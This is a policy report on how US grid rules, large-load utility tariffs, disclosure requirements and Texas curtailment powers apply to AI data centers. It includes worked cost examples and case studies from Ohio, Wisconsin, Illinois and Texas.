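Interruptible power appeals to developers because it lets a finished campus start operating when it might otherwise sit idle waiting for new transmission. An AI developer racing competitors would probably be glad to accept occasional interruptions to start a year or two earlier.

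These terms give limited leverage, however. An interim service ends once the upgrades are finished, and CHILLS can't last beyond seven years. The terms also allow interruptions only when a transmission line is full, generation is short or the wholesale price is high. A regulator worried about a particular training run couldn't use them to stop it while the grid had plenty of power.

### Who has authority over the connection?

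The dispute between federal and state authority is about whether connecting a data center counts as interstate transmission or as part of retail service.

Wilson and Li set out Secretary Wright's four arguments that FERC has authority over these connections. First, FERC already regulates how power plants connect, because connection is part of fair access to the transmission system, and large loads raise the same issue. Second, large-load connections directly affect wholesale rates. Third, a data center that asks to connect is requesting a transmission service that FERC already regulates. Fourth, federal connection rules would leave states in control of retail sales and siting.

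The case for the states starts with the Federal Power Act, which reserves retail sales and local distribution to them. A data center buys electricity for its own use, as a refinery does, and states have long overseen service to such customers. The argument about wholesale rates is also limited, because in 2016 the Supreme Court approved a reading of the Act that lets FERC regulate practices affecting those rates only if the effect is direct. Without that limit, almost any large customer's decision to use more power could become a federal matter.

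FERC's June orders took a narrower position than Wright's. FERC claimed exclusive authority over the transmission service that a utility buys on behalf of a large load, including the study that determines which upgrades are needed. It reasoned that the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which it regulates. Some states and utilities let a data center buy transmission separately from its electricity, and FERC claimed authority over those purchases too, citing a 2002 Supreme Court decision. It declined to settle who controls the other parts of the connection process.

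This division weakens a grid operator's power to curtail. PJM can tell a utility to reduce its total demand, but the utility may have thousands of customers. State rules and the data center's retail contract determine whether the data center takes the cut or shares it with the utility's other customers.

### Do the terms depend on what the computers are doing?

FERC's suggested definition of a large load depends on the load's size, its voltage and whether it is a new commercial or industrial customer at one site. A steel mill can qualify as well as an AI campus, and a campus faces the same terms whether it is training a model or answering users' questions.

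SPP's limit on how quickly demand may change could affect computing indirectly. The power draw of a large training run can rise and fall within about a second. If SPP enforced the limit over such short intervals, a developer might need batteries or software to smooth the draw, but it could still train the same model.

In November PJM also proposed rules specifically for "large computational loads", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The rules cover ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief grid disturbance. They treat computing separately because of how the equipment behaves electrically, regardless of what the computers are working on.

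FERC commissioner David Rosner told Utility Dive that in an emergency, data centers that don't serve critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, under rules written by the states. A state that adopted this idea would have to find out what each data center does and decide whether training an AI model is a critical function.

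## What does a large-load tariff bind a data center to?

Grid operators' terms mostly concern how a data center draws power. Its utility's large-load tariff, the published prices and contract terms for very large customers, largely determines what it pays and for how long. State commissions approve these tariffs, and the Smart Electric Power Alliance (SEPA), an industry nonprofit, helps run a public database of them. SEPA's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* counts 104 approved and proposed tariffs and service rules in 37 states on June 30, 2026, up from 77 three months earlier. Regulators approved 29 tariffs in 2025, about twice as many as in the previous seven years combined, according to Lindemann and Haynes's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026).

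Utilities use large-load tariffs to protect their other customers from stranded costs. Utilities recover the cost of new lines and substations through monthly bills over many years. The risk therefore continues after a campus opens, since the campus may close early or use half the power it asked for.

### AEP Ohio's terms

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had so many requests from data centers that it stopped accepting new ones. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered it to file a tariff for data centers. PUCO (2025) describes the order as adopting a settlement between the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. The tariff took effect two weeks later and covers data centers above 25 MW.

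The main terms for a new data center come from the utility's current tariff book, AEP Ohio (2026), and its plain-language guide, AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*:

| Part of the tariff | What AEP Ohio requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | At least eight years, plus the ramp period | A campus leaves before its bills have paid for the grid works |
| Ramp schedule | At least 50% of full capacity in year one, then 65%, 80% and 90%, with full capacity after four years at most | A developer reserves power long before it can use it |
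| Minimum bill | Payment for up to 85% of the contracted capacity, used or not | A developer asks for more than it needs |
| Collateral | Half of the minimum charges for the whole contract, at signing | A developer goes bankrupt |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges, and no exit until five years after the ramp | A customer leaves early |
| Transfer limit | At most 25% of capacity may go to another data center, and the two may not pay each other for it | A speculator reserves capacity in order to sell it |

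Before the campus opens, the developer must also control its site and pay for a study. It must repay all of AEP Ohio's construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months.

The contracted capacity is also a maximum. If a campus exceeds it by more than 1 MW, AEP Ohio can ask the commission for permission to suspend service. Any addition above 100 kW needs a new contract, so a developer that wants to fill another hall with chips has to go back to the utility.

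### The minimum bill for a 200 MW campus

Suppose a company with no other new data centers in AEP Ohio's territory signs for 200 MW, connects at transmission voltage and takes the full four years to ramp up. Assume the September 2026 rates last for the whole contract.

The tariff's formula for a customer this size is 57.5 MW plus everything above 75 MW, which comes to 182.5 MW. But the minimum can't exceed 85 percent of the contract, so the customer pays for 170 MW. At $6.74 per kilowatt per month for transmission, plus fixed monthly charges of $26,800, the minimum bill is:

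(170,000 kW × $6.74) + $26,800 = $1,172,600 a month, or about $14.1 million a year

The bill is lower during the ramp:

| Contract year | Contracted capacity | Minimum billed demand | Minimum bill for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 85 MW | $7.2 million |
| 2 | 130 MW | 110.5 MW | $9.3 million |
| 3 | 160 MW | 136 MW | $11.3 million |
| 4 | 180 MW | 153 MW | $12.7 million |
| 5 to 12 | 200 MW | 170 MW | $14.1 million |

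The total commitment is about $153 million over twelve years. This excludes AEP Ohio's other surcharges, so the true minimum is higher. It also excludes the electricity itself, which would cost about $88 million a year at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour if the campus always ran at full capacity.

The company saves little by leaving early. It can't leave until the end of year nine, and it then owes three years of minimum charges, about $42 million, the same amount it would have paid by staying to year twelve. If the data center never switches on, AEP Ohio can bill the company for the full 200 MW throughout, about $198 million in total.

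The collateral would be about $77 million at signing, compared with a $10 million deposit in Texas for the same campus. It falls by a year's minimum charges for each year of on-time payment, so it would reach zero after seven years. But a company doesn't have to post collateral if it has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Microsoft would presumably pass that test. A young AI company without a credit rating would need to post the collateral or find a guarantor that passes.

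### What happened to AEP Ohio's pipeline

Before the tariff, 50 data center customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Requests fell to about 13 GW when the utility asked who would pay for a study, The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports. By February 2026, after seeing their contracts, developers had signed for 5,642 MW, 81 percent less than the original 30 GW.

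About 70 percent of the lost megawatts dropped out at the study stage, when the only new payment due was a fee of $10,000 to $100,000. The average request was for 600 MW, and no serious developer would abandon a campus that size over a $100,000 fee. Many of these requests were therefore probably speculative, though developers also knew what they would have to commit to later in the contract. The second drop, from 13 GW to 5.6 GW, is better evidence that the minimum bills and collateral had an effect.

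AEP Ohio credits the tariff for the drop in proposed projects. The timing supports that, but the totals don't show what happened to the missing projects. Some may have been duplicates, and the developers of others may have moved to another utility or decided to generate their own power. Experts who spoke to Utility Dive thought it was too soon to know whether large-load tariffs were working as intended.

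When the commission approved the tariff, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association called it discriminatory and short of evidence and warned that it would discourage investment, according to the group's own account, *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025). The group later argued that AEP Ohio's 13 GW forecast was still at least 3.3 GW too high. Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* reports the group's objection that the utility was treating speculative requests as guaranteed load because of the 85 percent minimum. A signed contract makes payment more certain, but it doesn't prove that a campus will use the power.

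Most of the data center capacity under contract is also exempt from the new terms. AEP Ohio has signed contracts for nearly 18 GW, including older agreements, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Its Ohio customers' combined demand has peaked at 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years, WOWO reports. Developers signed for about 12 GW of the 18 GW before the tariff, and that capacity keeps its old contract lengths and collateral terms, with a minimum bill based on 60 percent of capacity.

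### The bill beside the cost of the chips

The tariff is much less of a deterrent to a company about to fill the building with AI chips. At about 1,500 watts per H100, the figure from xAI's Memphis site, 200 MW can run about 133,000 of them. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would cost $3.3 billion. The minimum annual bill is 0.4 percent of that, and the whole twelve-year commitment is less than 5 percent.

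Delay costs such a company far more than minimum bills do. If the chips last five years, they lose about $1.8 million in value each day, so eight idle days cost as much as a year of minimum bills. A developer would willingly pay twice AEP Ohio's minimum to switch on a month earlier.

A much higher minimum bill would deter more, but it would have to rise almost fivefold to equal even a tenth of the value the chips lose each year. Utility regulators would have trouble justifying that increase, since tariffs exist to recover the cost of serving customers and a charge far above that cost invites a legal challenge. The higher bill would also give developers another reason to generate their own power.

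The minimum bill doesn't encourage a data center to compute less, either. The company owes it even if the campus is idle, so once it has signed, it has a financial reason to use the power it is paying for anyway. A company that paused a training run for safety reasons would still owe the minimum, but the sum is too small to deter it much.

### Other states and two disputes

AEP's utilities in other states have similar terms. AEP's presentation to PJM (September 2025) describes contracts that can run 12 years or more and minimums above 80 percent. Pennsylvania's utility commission has proposed a somewhat looser model for its utilities. Lindemann and Haynes list a minimum term of five years, a minimum bill based on 80 percent of contracted demand, and security that covers the necessary grid upgrades. After the initial term, a customer could cut its contracted load by up to 20 percent. The model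 would apply from 50 MW at one site, or 100 MW across several, and would offer lower charges to customers that accept interruptions. Each data center would also have to contribute annually to a fund for households that struggle with their bills.

In Wisconsin, the dispute is over who bears the risk when a utility builds for one very large customer. Microsoft is expanding its Mount Pleasant campus under a 15-year service contract with the utility We Energies, as Kiefer reports in *Mount Pleasant data center contract retains power plant provision* (2026). American Transmission Co. (ATC), an affiliate of We Energies, owns the high-voltage lines. In May 2026 the state commission ordered data centers to pay a minimum transmission charge based on their projected use, which one commissioner called a "temporary stopgap measure", according to Insight on Business' *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back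 to the drawing board*. ATC and We Energies then negotiated agreements for Microsoft's campus and asked FERC to approve them.

Microsoft objected in August that the two affiliated companies had written the agreements without its input, Utility Dive reports. It said that it might have to pay twice for the same facilities, while We Energies' other customers could still end up paying for some of them. It also opposed the early termination fee, arguing that if it left before the 15-year mark, it could owe far more than the remaining value of the lines, Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reports. Microsoft asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge.

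ATC and We Energies say the agreements protect other customers if Microsoft uses less capacity than planned. ATC asks for a minimum-charge agreement when construction costs exceed $100 million or the equipment will serve more than 100 MW, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The state commission found the related construction agreements better than past practice but still inadequate. Wisconsin's Citizens Utility Board, which represents ratepayers, thinks the minimum charges are too low because ATC based them on its standard rates, and a campus this size needs unusually expensive infrastructure.

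The sums in Wisconsin are much larger than in the Ohio example. We Energies expects its data center customers to pay $564 million for transmission over two years, according to WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC's plans*. But Microsoft's campus alone should exceed 2 GW by 2028, and its chips would cost more than $35 billion at the prices assumed above. Microsoft says it is willing to pay for the infrastructure it needs. It objects to the contract, including the control the power companies would have over the timing of the upgrades, as Columbia Gorge News notes.

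In the Illinois dispute, a planned data center may lose its place altogether. PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture of two developers, plans to build the 1.8 GW, $20 billion project in Joliet. The local utility, Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), notified FERC that it was canceling the project's transmission security agreement, the contract under which the developer guarantees payment for grid works. The developer says ComEd also canceled a retail service agreement that was awaiting state approval.

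PowerHouse Hillwood sued, and on August 14 it asked FERC to reject ComEd's cancellation. It says the two companies disagree about when a security deposit was due. It accuses ComEd of abusing a monopoly and points out that FERC has standard contract terms for connecting power plants but none yet for large loads. ComEd presumably considers the deposit late, but Utility Dive's account relies on the developer's filing and doesn't give ComEd's reasons.

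If ComEd prevails, the developer could lose a $20 billion project for missing a deposit date. Losing a project is a far stronger sanction than any minimum bill, and it works on rich companies as well as poor ones. But a utility can impose it only when the customer has broken the contract, so its use depends on what the contract requires.

### Do any of these tariffs regulate the computing?

AEP Ohio's tariff defines a data center as a facility used mainly for storing, processing and distributing electronic information. The definition covers both training and inference, and the price is the same for each. The features that Lindemann and Haynes list for Pennsylvania's model tariff don't distinguish between the two either.

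One AEP Ohio clause comes close to restricting the computing itself. Customers must promise in writing not to let their load rise and fall in a way that disturbs the grid's frequency, and the utility may disconnect them if it detects a breach. A large training run could cause such swings, but the developer could smooth its power draw and keep training, as it could under SPP's limit on how quickly demand may change.

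Before AEP Ohio serves a "mobile data center", one whose equipment is easy to move, the customer must also swear under penalty of perjury that neither it nor its affiliates have ties to a foreign adversary. AEP Ohio may disconnect the site immediately if it believes in good faith that the statement is false. Ohio's commission has therefore accepted at least one condition unrelated to the cost of wires, though this condition applies only to mobile sites and not to ordinary AI campuses.

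## What must data centers disclose about their electricity use, and who may see it?

Disclosure rules can cover three kinds of information about a data center:

- Planned demand: the size, location and timetable in a connection request, along with any generators the developer intends to install.
- Metered demand: the power the campus actually draws, which a meter may record monthly, every 15 minutes or continuously.
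- Computing activity: what the servers do with the power, such as training a model, answering users' questions or mining bitcoin.

The figures collected under connection rules are mostly for planned demand. Utilities need metered figures for billing, and some grid operators want them too. SPP requires them in real time. PJM opened its registry of large customers on October 12, 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago. The registry's threshold is 50 MW at one location, according to The Vanguard USA.

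Grid regulators have asked little about computing activity beyond whether a customer's equipment consists of computers. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC's proposed reliability standards would apply to "computational loads" of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. That definition could cover both a bitcoin mine and a campus training a frontier model. NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

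### What Senate Bill 6 collects and who sees it

Texas's Senate Bill 6 gives officials more information about planned demand but keeps most of it from the public. A developer must tell its utility about any similar request elsewhere in the state, though the law lets it "withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details". A developer that has applied to three utilities for one campus can therefore inform each without disclosing the locations of the other two requests.

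The act tells the state commission to stop utilities from sharing these disclosures with anyone except the commission and ERCOT, so utilities can't compare them with each other. Only the commission and ERCOT can look for duplicates across the state, and some of the disclosures they receive may be anonymous. ERCOT can also compare the applications themselves, which should make it easier to spot two requests with the same size and date.

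Once connected, a large customer must tell its utility about its backup generators if they can't export power to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand. A 500 MW campus would meet that threshold with 250 MW of diesel generators. The utility passes the information to ERCOT, which may call on those generators in an emergency. This requirement doesn't cover how often the customer runs them.

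The act also gives ERCOT access to information that utilities collect, but only to ensure compliance with the standards for transmission planning. That purpose plainly covers checking the size and timing of a request, but probably not searching an operating campus's power data for signs of a training run.

| Information | Who receives it | Limits on further disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A similar request elsewhere in Texas | The utility, which may pass it to the commission or ERCOT | The customer may hide sensitive details, and the utility may not share it with anyone else |
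| Backup generators able to serve half the site | The utility, which must pass it to ERCOT | None in this clause, though other rules may protect it |
| Other information collected under the connection standards | The utility, with access for ERCOT | Customer-specific or competitively sensitive details are exempt from Texas's public records law |
| The decision on attaching a campus to an existing power plant | The public, on the commission's website | The commission must leave out confidential details |

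Journalists therefore can't use public records requests to get the customer details that ERCOT obtains through its planning access. Neighbors and campaign groups can't get them by joining a co-location case either, because the act limits the parties to the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and those making the deal.

ERCOT plans to publish individual answers to its 2026 audit in January 2027, but only from developers that consent, KEDT reports.

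### The missing national count

Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* explains that a Harvard-led team had to estimate how much electricity the largest data centers use because there is no official count. The team took 675 candidate sites from a data vendor and confirmed 403 of them using satellite images and building maps. It then multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of the average share of that capacity in use. The team arrived at a total of about 82 terawatt-hours (82 million megawatt-hours) for the year to April 2025.

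The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW. At full capacity, they would have used about 141 terawatt-hours, so the estimate implies that they ran at 58 percent of capacity. If they ran at 80 percent instead, the total would be 113 terawatt-hours. Meter readings would show how much they actually used, but the researchers didn't have them. The study's lead author, Gianluca Guidi, said there was "very little facility-level information" about data centers' environmental footprint, according to WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026).

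The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 to try to fill this gap. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site. EIA administrator Tristan Abbey called the work a "data exploration exercise" in Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

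In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) wrote that its pilot surveys covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, the type and size of the building, and "server metrics". To reduce the work involved, EIA asked each site only some of the questions. The agency wrote that it planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

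On November 27 EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, with about 1,400 respondents. EIA wants to start in 2027 and collect the previous year's figures annually. Comments close on January 26, 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The notice doesn't say whether answering would be compulsory.

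EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. The law also restricts the answers to statistical uses, so EIA couldn't give one company's figures to an agency looking for undeclared training runs. Some aggregates would still reveal too much. The Harvard-led study counted only two large sites in Wyoming. If different companies own the two sites, and the sites account for nearly all of the state's data center consumption, each company could subtract its own use from a published state total and learn roughly what the other used.

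The survey would also be slow. A campus that began operating in January 2027 would first report a year's consumption in 2028, and by then it could have finished several frontier training runs.

### How crypto miners stopped an earlier survey

EIA has good reason to follow the ordinary procedure this time. In January 2024 it tried to use emergency rules to survey cryptocurrency miners monthly about each facility's energy use and where its electricity came from. EIA told the miners that the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 made their answers mandatory. Senator Warren's office pointed out in 2026 that the act lets EIA require data from major energy consumers.

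The survey also needed OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally requires a period for public comment. An agency can skip that step if the delay is likely to cause public harm. EIA argued that a rising bitcoin price could encourage more mining while a cold snap was already pushing up electricity demand. OMB approved the survey within days. EIA estimated that the survey would take each company half an hour a month and all companies combined 246 hours over the maximum of 180 days, which implies about 82 companies.

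The first answers were due on February 23. The day before, the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued. According to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit, Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024), they argued that the emergency made no sense because miners are among the first customers to cut power use in a cold snap. EIA's administrator offered not to enforce the survey for a month, but a federal judge in Waco wanted a binding order and halted the survey for 14 days.

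The judge gave his reasons in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2024). He thought the plaintiffs were likely to win because EIA's facts fell "far short" of justifying an emergency request. He also called the 30-minute estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading", since the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on the survey. They could not recover the cost of that work from the government, so he counted it as irreparable harm.

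OMB withdrew the emergency survey three days later. In a settlement on March 1, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to seek public comment before collecting similar data. The government also paid $2,199.45 toward the plaintiffs' expenses, according to Orrick (2024). The Climate Litigation Database records that the parties then asked the court to close the case, so it ended without a final ruling. Earthjustice's *U.S. Energy Information Administration to Advance New Survey* reports that later that year EIA announced a second attempt at the survey, this time with public comment.

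A compulsory survey of AI data centers is still possible after this case. The judge objected to the emergency procedure but didn't rule that EIA lacks the power to demand energy data. EIA's estimate of the work involved is also more realistic now, at about 8.7 hours for each annual response to the 2026 form.

A survey launched without waiting for public comment would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge. EIA would need evidence that waiting was likely to cause harm, and a general worry about AI's demand for power probably wouldn't be enough. The miners got their restraining order in a day, and an AI company could point to the same unrecoverable costs.

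EIA would also have trouble asking about the computing itself. Its notice covers "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which might include the share of a site's electricity used for training. But EIA would find it hard to justify asking about a model's capabilities as part of collecting energy data.

### The European Union's reports

The European Union already collects annual reports on individual data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, a lower threshold than EIA's. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 European Commission regulation, operators report their electricity and water use, renewable energy, reused heat, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The capacity and traffic figures describe the computing equipment more closely than the data required by American grid rules, but they don't identify a training run.

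The 2024 regulation makes national and EU-wide totals public but keeps figures for individual sites confidential. The directive does require operators to publish information about their own sites, but exempts trade secrets.

### Customer confidentiality and non-disclosure agreements

American utilities usually treat a customer's electricity use as confidential, under state rules or their own policies. A private utility has no general duty to answer public records requests, so outsiders often depend on what it files with its regulator. Even those filings may have the customer's name and load blacked out.

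Developers often have the utility, and sometimes local officials, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bars them from revealing who is behind a project or how much power it needs. A developer still buying land has an ordinary commercial reason to want one, because sellers would ask for more money if they knew the buyer was a large AI company.

A nondisclosure agreement binds only its signers and normally allows legally required disclosures. It can keep a project secret from neighbors and competitors for months, but it shouldn't prevent a state commission from using its legal powers to get the same information. A city-owned utility has less freedom to promise secrecy, because public records laws cover its documents unless an exemption applies.

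### What the courts have decided about meter data

The best-known ruling on smart meters concerns homes. Residents of Naperville, Illinois, objected that their city-owned utility recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. They said this violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. Judge Kanne (2018) wrote the federal appeals court's opinion in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*.

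The court held that collecting the data was a search, because such frequent readings can reveal when people sleep and which appliances they use. It rejected the city's argument that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity, reasoning that they had no real choice because anyone in Naperville who wanted power had to accept a smart meter.

The residents still lost, because the court found the search reasonable. The data helped the utility run the grid and restore power after outages. Utility staff collected it, and the police needed a warrant or court order to get it. Kanne warned that the court's conclusion could change if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access.

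Very little of this carries over directly to a data center. Much of the reasoning rests on the privacy of the home, and businesses generally get weaker protection. A company that negotiates a contract for 500 MW has agreed to metering more freely than a householder who needs electricity. If the utility is private, its own metering isn't normally a government search.

Government access to the utility's records is a separate question, because people often lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, under the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), another appeals court allowed investigators to obtain a household's ordinary meter readings from a utility without a warrant. Kanne did not apply that case because the Naperville residents were challenging the collection of the data itself. He also doubted that the doctrine would cover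 smart meters in homes.

An agency with the right statutory power could therefore probably get a data center's monthly or 15-minute readings from its utility without a warrant. The bigger obstacle is probably finding a statute that authorizes the request. Second-by-second data is a harder case because it would contain 900 readings for every one that Naperville took, and a company could argue that such detailed records expose its operations in a way that a utility bill doesn't.

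### Is the secrecy justified?

Data center companies have real secrets to protect. The crypto miners told the court in Waco that EIA's survey could expose their business strategy, and AI developers could make a stronger version of the same argument. A rival that learned a campus was drawing 300 MW could infer, at 1,500 watts per H100, that the campus was running the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. Detailed readings could also show when new chips arrived and how fully the company was using them. Disclosing exact locations and backup arrangements might help a saboteur.

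These arguments are much weaker for a site's total capacity, which outsiders such as Epoch AI can often estimate. A large competitor can afford to make its own estimate, but a small town deciding whether to accept a campus probably can't, so keeping the official figure secret withholds more from residents than from competitors.

Other customers also have an interest in accurate data, because bad forecasts can leave them with stranded costs. Utilities, regulators and investors all work from estimates today, Voltgrid News notes. Texas utility commissioner Courtney Hjaltman appealed to the companies' self-interest, KEDT reports, telling them that publishing their audit answers would show, before the legislature met, that they were good neighbors.

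A reasonable compromise would be to publish each large site's contracted capacity and annual consumption, and to give regulators more detailed readings in confidence. Companies would still lose some confidentiality. If a 500 MW campus used 2.2 terawatt-hours in a year, anyone could work out that it had run at about half its capacity. Publishing the figures a year late would reduce the harm, because rivals would often learn how busy the campus had been only after its owner had released the models it trained there.

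## When may a grid operator order a data center off the grid?

As a last resort, every American grid operator can order firm load shed, in which utilities disconnect some customers. This keeps the whole grid from collapsing when demand is about to exceed supply. A data center can lose power this way like any other customer. Texas's Senate Bill 6 adds powers aimed at large customers, and in 2026 the federal government repeatedly authorized grid operators to call on data centers' backup generators.

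The Texas act that the press called a "kill switch" contains four separate powers, which have different triggers and apply to different customers. ERCOT, the grid operator, gives the instructions, but utilities or the data centers themselves carry them out. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* instead describes a law that lets the grid operator "remotely disconnect data centers" when the grid is under extreme stress.

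### The four powers in Senate Bill 6

| Power | Who orders it and who cuts the load | What must happen first | Which loads | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load-shed protocol, section 39.170(a) | ERCOT orders load shed and the utility cuts the customer's supply | Firm load shed | Customers at transmission voltage that connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial loads and critical gas facilities | None in the text |
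| Backup order, section 37.0561(e) | ERCOT directs the utility, which makes the customer run its generators or curtail | ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with enough backup generation for half their demand | None in the text |
| Co-location conditions, section 39.169 | The state commission sets the conditions, ERCOT gives the instruction and the data center cuts its load | An actual or expected grid emergency | New loads above 75 MW that attach to an existing power plant | None, under the commission's rule |
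| Paid service, section 39.170(b) | ERCOT calls on the customer, which cuts its own load | An expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Volunteers with a demand of at least 75 MW | Yes, through competitive bidding |

The load-shed protocol comes closest to a kill switch. Before a customer connects, its utility must have a plan for cutting it off during firm load shed and must install any equipment needed to carry out the plan, though the text doesn't require remote control. The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as feasible, so that the shutdown is orderly.

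The Texas act ensures that a utility can cut off a new data center campus, but it doesn't require the utility to cut off data centers before homes. That order depends on the utility's plans and ERCOT's rules. Legislators had in mind Winter Storm Uri, the 2021 freeze in which millions of Texas households lost power while some industrial sites kept running.

The load-shed protocol has no minimum size and depends on the voltage at which the customer connects. The Texas Legislature applied the 75 MW threshold to the paid service and, through the connection standards, to the backup order and the co-location review. A developer that builds a 74 MW campus to stay under the threshold would therefore avoid those three powers but still be subject to the load-shed protocol. Summaries of the law often apply the threshold to the protocol too, as Utility Dive did when the governor signed the bill.

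The backup order has more gaps. It covers only the backup generators that customers must disclose to their utilities. That excludes a campus with generators for 49 percent of its demand and an older campus that never expands. The customer can also choose whether to comply by running its generators or by curtailing its demand. Read literally, the order would let a 500 MW campus with 250 MW of generators run them all and keep drawing the other 250 MW from the grid.

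ERCOT must set a threshold, before or during an emergency alert, at which it can warn these customers that an order may follow. It can give the order only after it has deployed all the reserves and demand cuts it buys from generators and customers, except the reserves that steady the grid's frequency. The act doesn't excuse a customer from emissions limits, so an air permit could restrict how long its diesel generators run. When ERCOT calculates wholesale prices, it must treat the ordered cut as firm load shed. Otherwise the drop in demand could make power look less scarce than it is.

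Data center companies lobbied for 24 hours' warning before ERCOT could cut off their grid power. They got it only in the service that pays customers to cut their use. Customers that join must stay off the grid until the emergency ends or they can safely return. The service excludes those that already cut their use when wholesale prices rise, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for cuts they would make anyway. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that advance warning matters to data centers with equipment worth billions, but it wasn't clear how many would sign up.

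### A Texas freeze in time order

Suppose forecasters expect a severe freeze to leave Texas short of power on Tuesday evening. Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*, gives some of the reserve levels at which ERCOT acts. They refer to capacity that can respond immediately if a power plant fails. Combined with the act, they suggest roughly this sequence:

1. By Monday evening, ERCOT calls on customers in the paid service, who need a full day's notice.
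2. On Tuesday afternoon, with an emergency now likely, ERCOT instructs co-located data centers to get off the grid. The power plants beside them send their output to everyone else.
3. Reserves fall below 3,100 MW and ERCOT doesn't expect them to recover within 30 minutes. It calls on customers that have registered for voluntary early curtailment, assuming its software for that program is ready.
4. Reserves fall below 3,000 MW. ERCOT can now deploy its Emergency Response Service, made up of customers and generators under contract to respond within 10 or 30 minutes. It also warns campuses with large backup generators, if it hasn't already.
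5. ERCOT runs out of market services, apart from those that steady the frequency. It directs utilities to make the campuses with large backup generators run them or curtail.
6. ERCOT declares the highest level of emergency, Energy Emergency Alert 3, and orders firm load shed. Utilities can now cut off new transmission-voltage customers under the protocols, along with ordinary customers.

The actual sequence could differ. In June 2026 ERCOT hadn't settled the trigger points for its new curtailment software. National reliability standards also let a grid operator go straight to the highest alert, which it might do if several large power plants failed within minutes. A service that needs a day's notice would be useless then, and a 30-minute instruction might come too late, so the operator would rely mostly on load shedding.

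### The Crusoe and Goodnight Wind orders

The Texas commission has already used its co-location power on one campus. Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, is developing the Goodnight campus with Google in the Texas Panhandle. Two of its data centers, Load One at 265 MW and Load Two at 260 MW, are to share a grid connection with Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW wind farm. The data centers would use the farm's output when the wind blows and draw the rest of their power from the grid.

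The commission approved the arrangement for Load One 5–0 on April 23, 2026. *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* (Webb, 2026) reported that one regulator called it the "first of its kind" on the state's main grid. The commissioners indicated that service could be interrupted in an emergency with an hour's notice or less.

In July the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) approved Load Two. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the main conditions. Load Two must disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' advance notice, but only "when practicable". The data center gets no payment for shutting down, and it can't join any paid program for cutting demand. According to Construction Dive, it must also physically open its breakers if necessary.

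These conditions also bind later owners. The companies must return to the commission in three to five years so it can decide whether to extend, change or drop the conditions. The order also leaves Load Two out of the calculation of how much demand two local electric cooperatives must cut during load shed. Without that exclusion, the cooperatives' other members could face longer outages because of a data center that was already off.

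The companies raised four main objections.

The most practical objection was to the time limit. According to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case*, Crusoe argued that an AI data center needs at least an hour to shut down, and that a faster shutdown could cause "cascading hardware failures across server clusters" and destroy work in progress. The commission replied that developers accept the risk voluntarily in exchange for a faster connection, and that the grid's needs override concerns about one company's hardware, so it didn't have to decide whether Crusoe was right about the damage.

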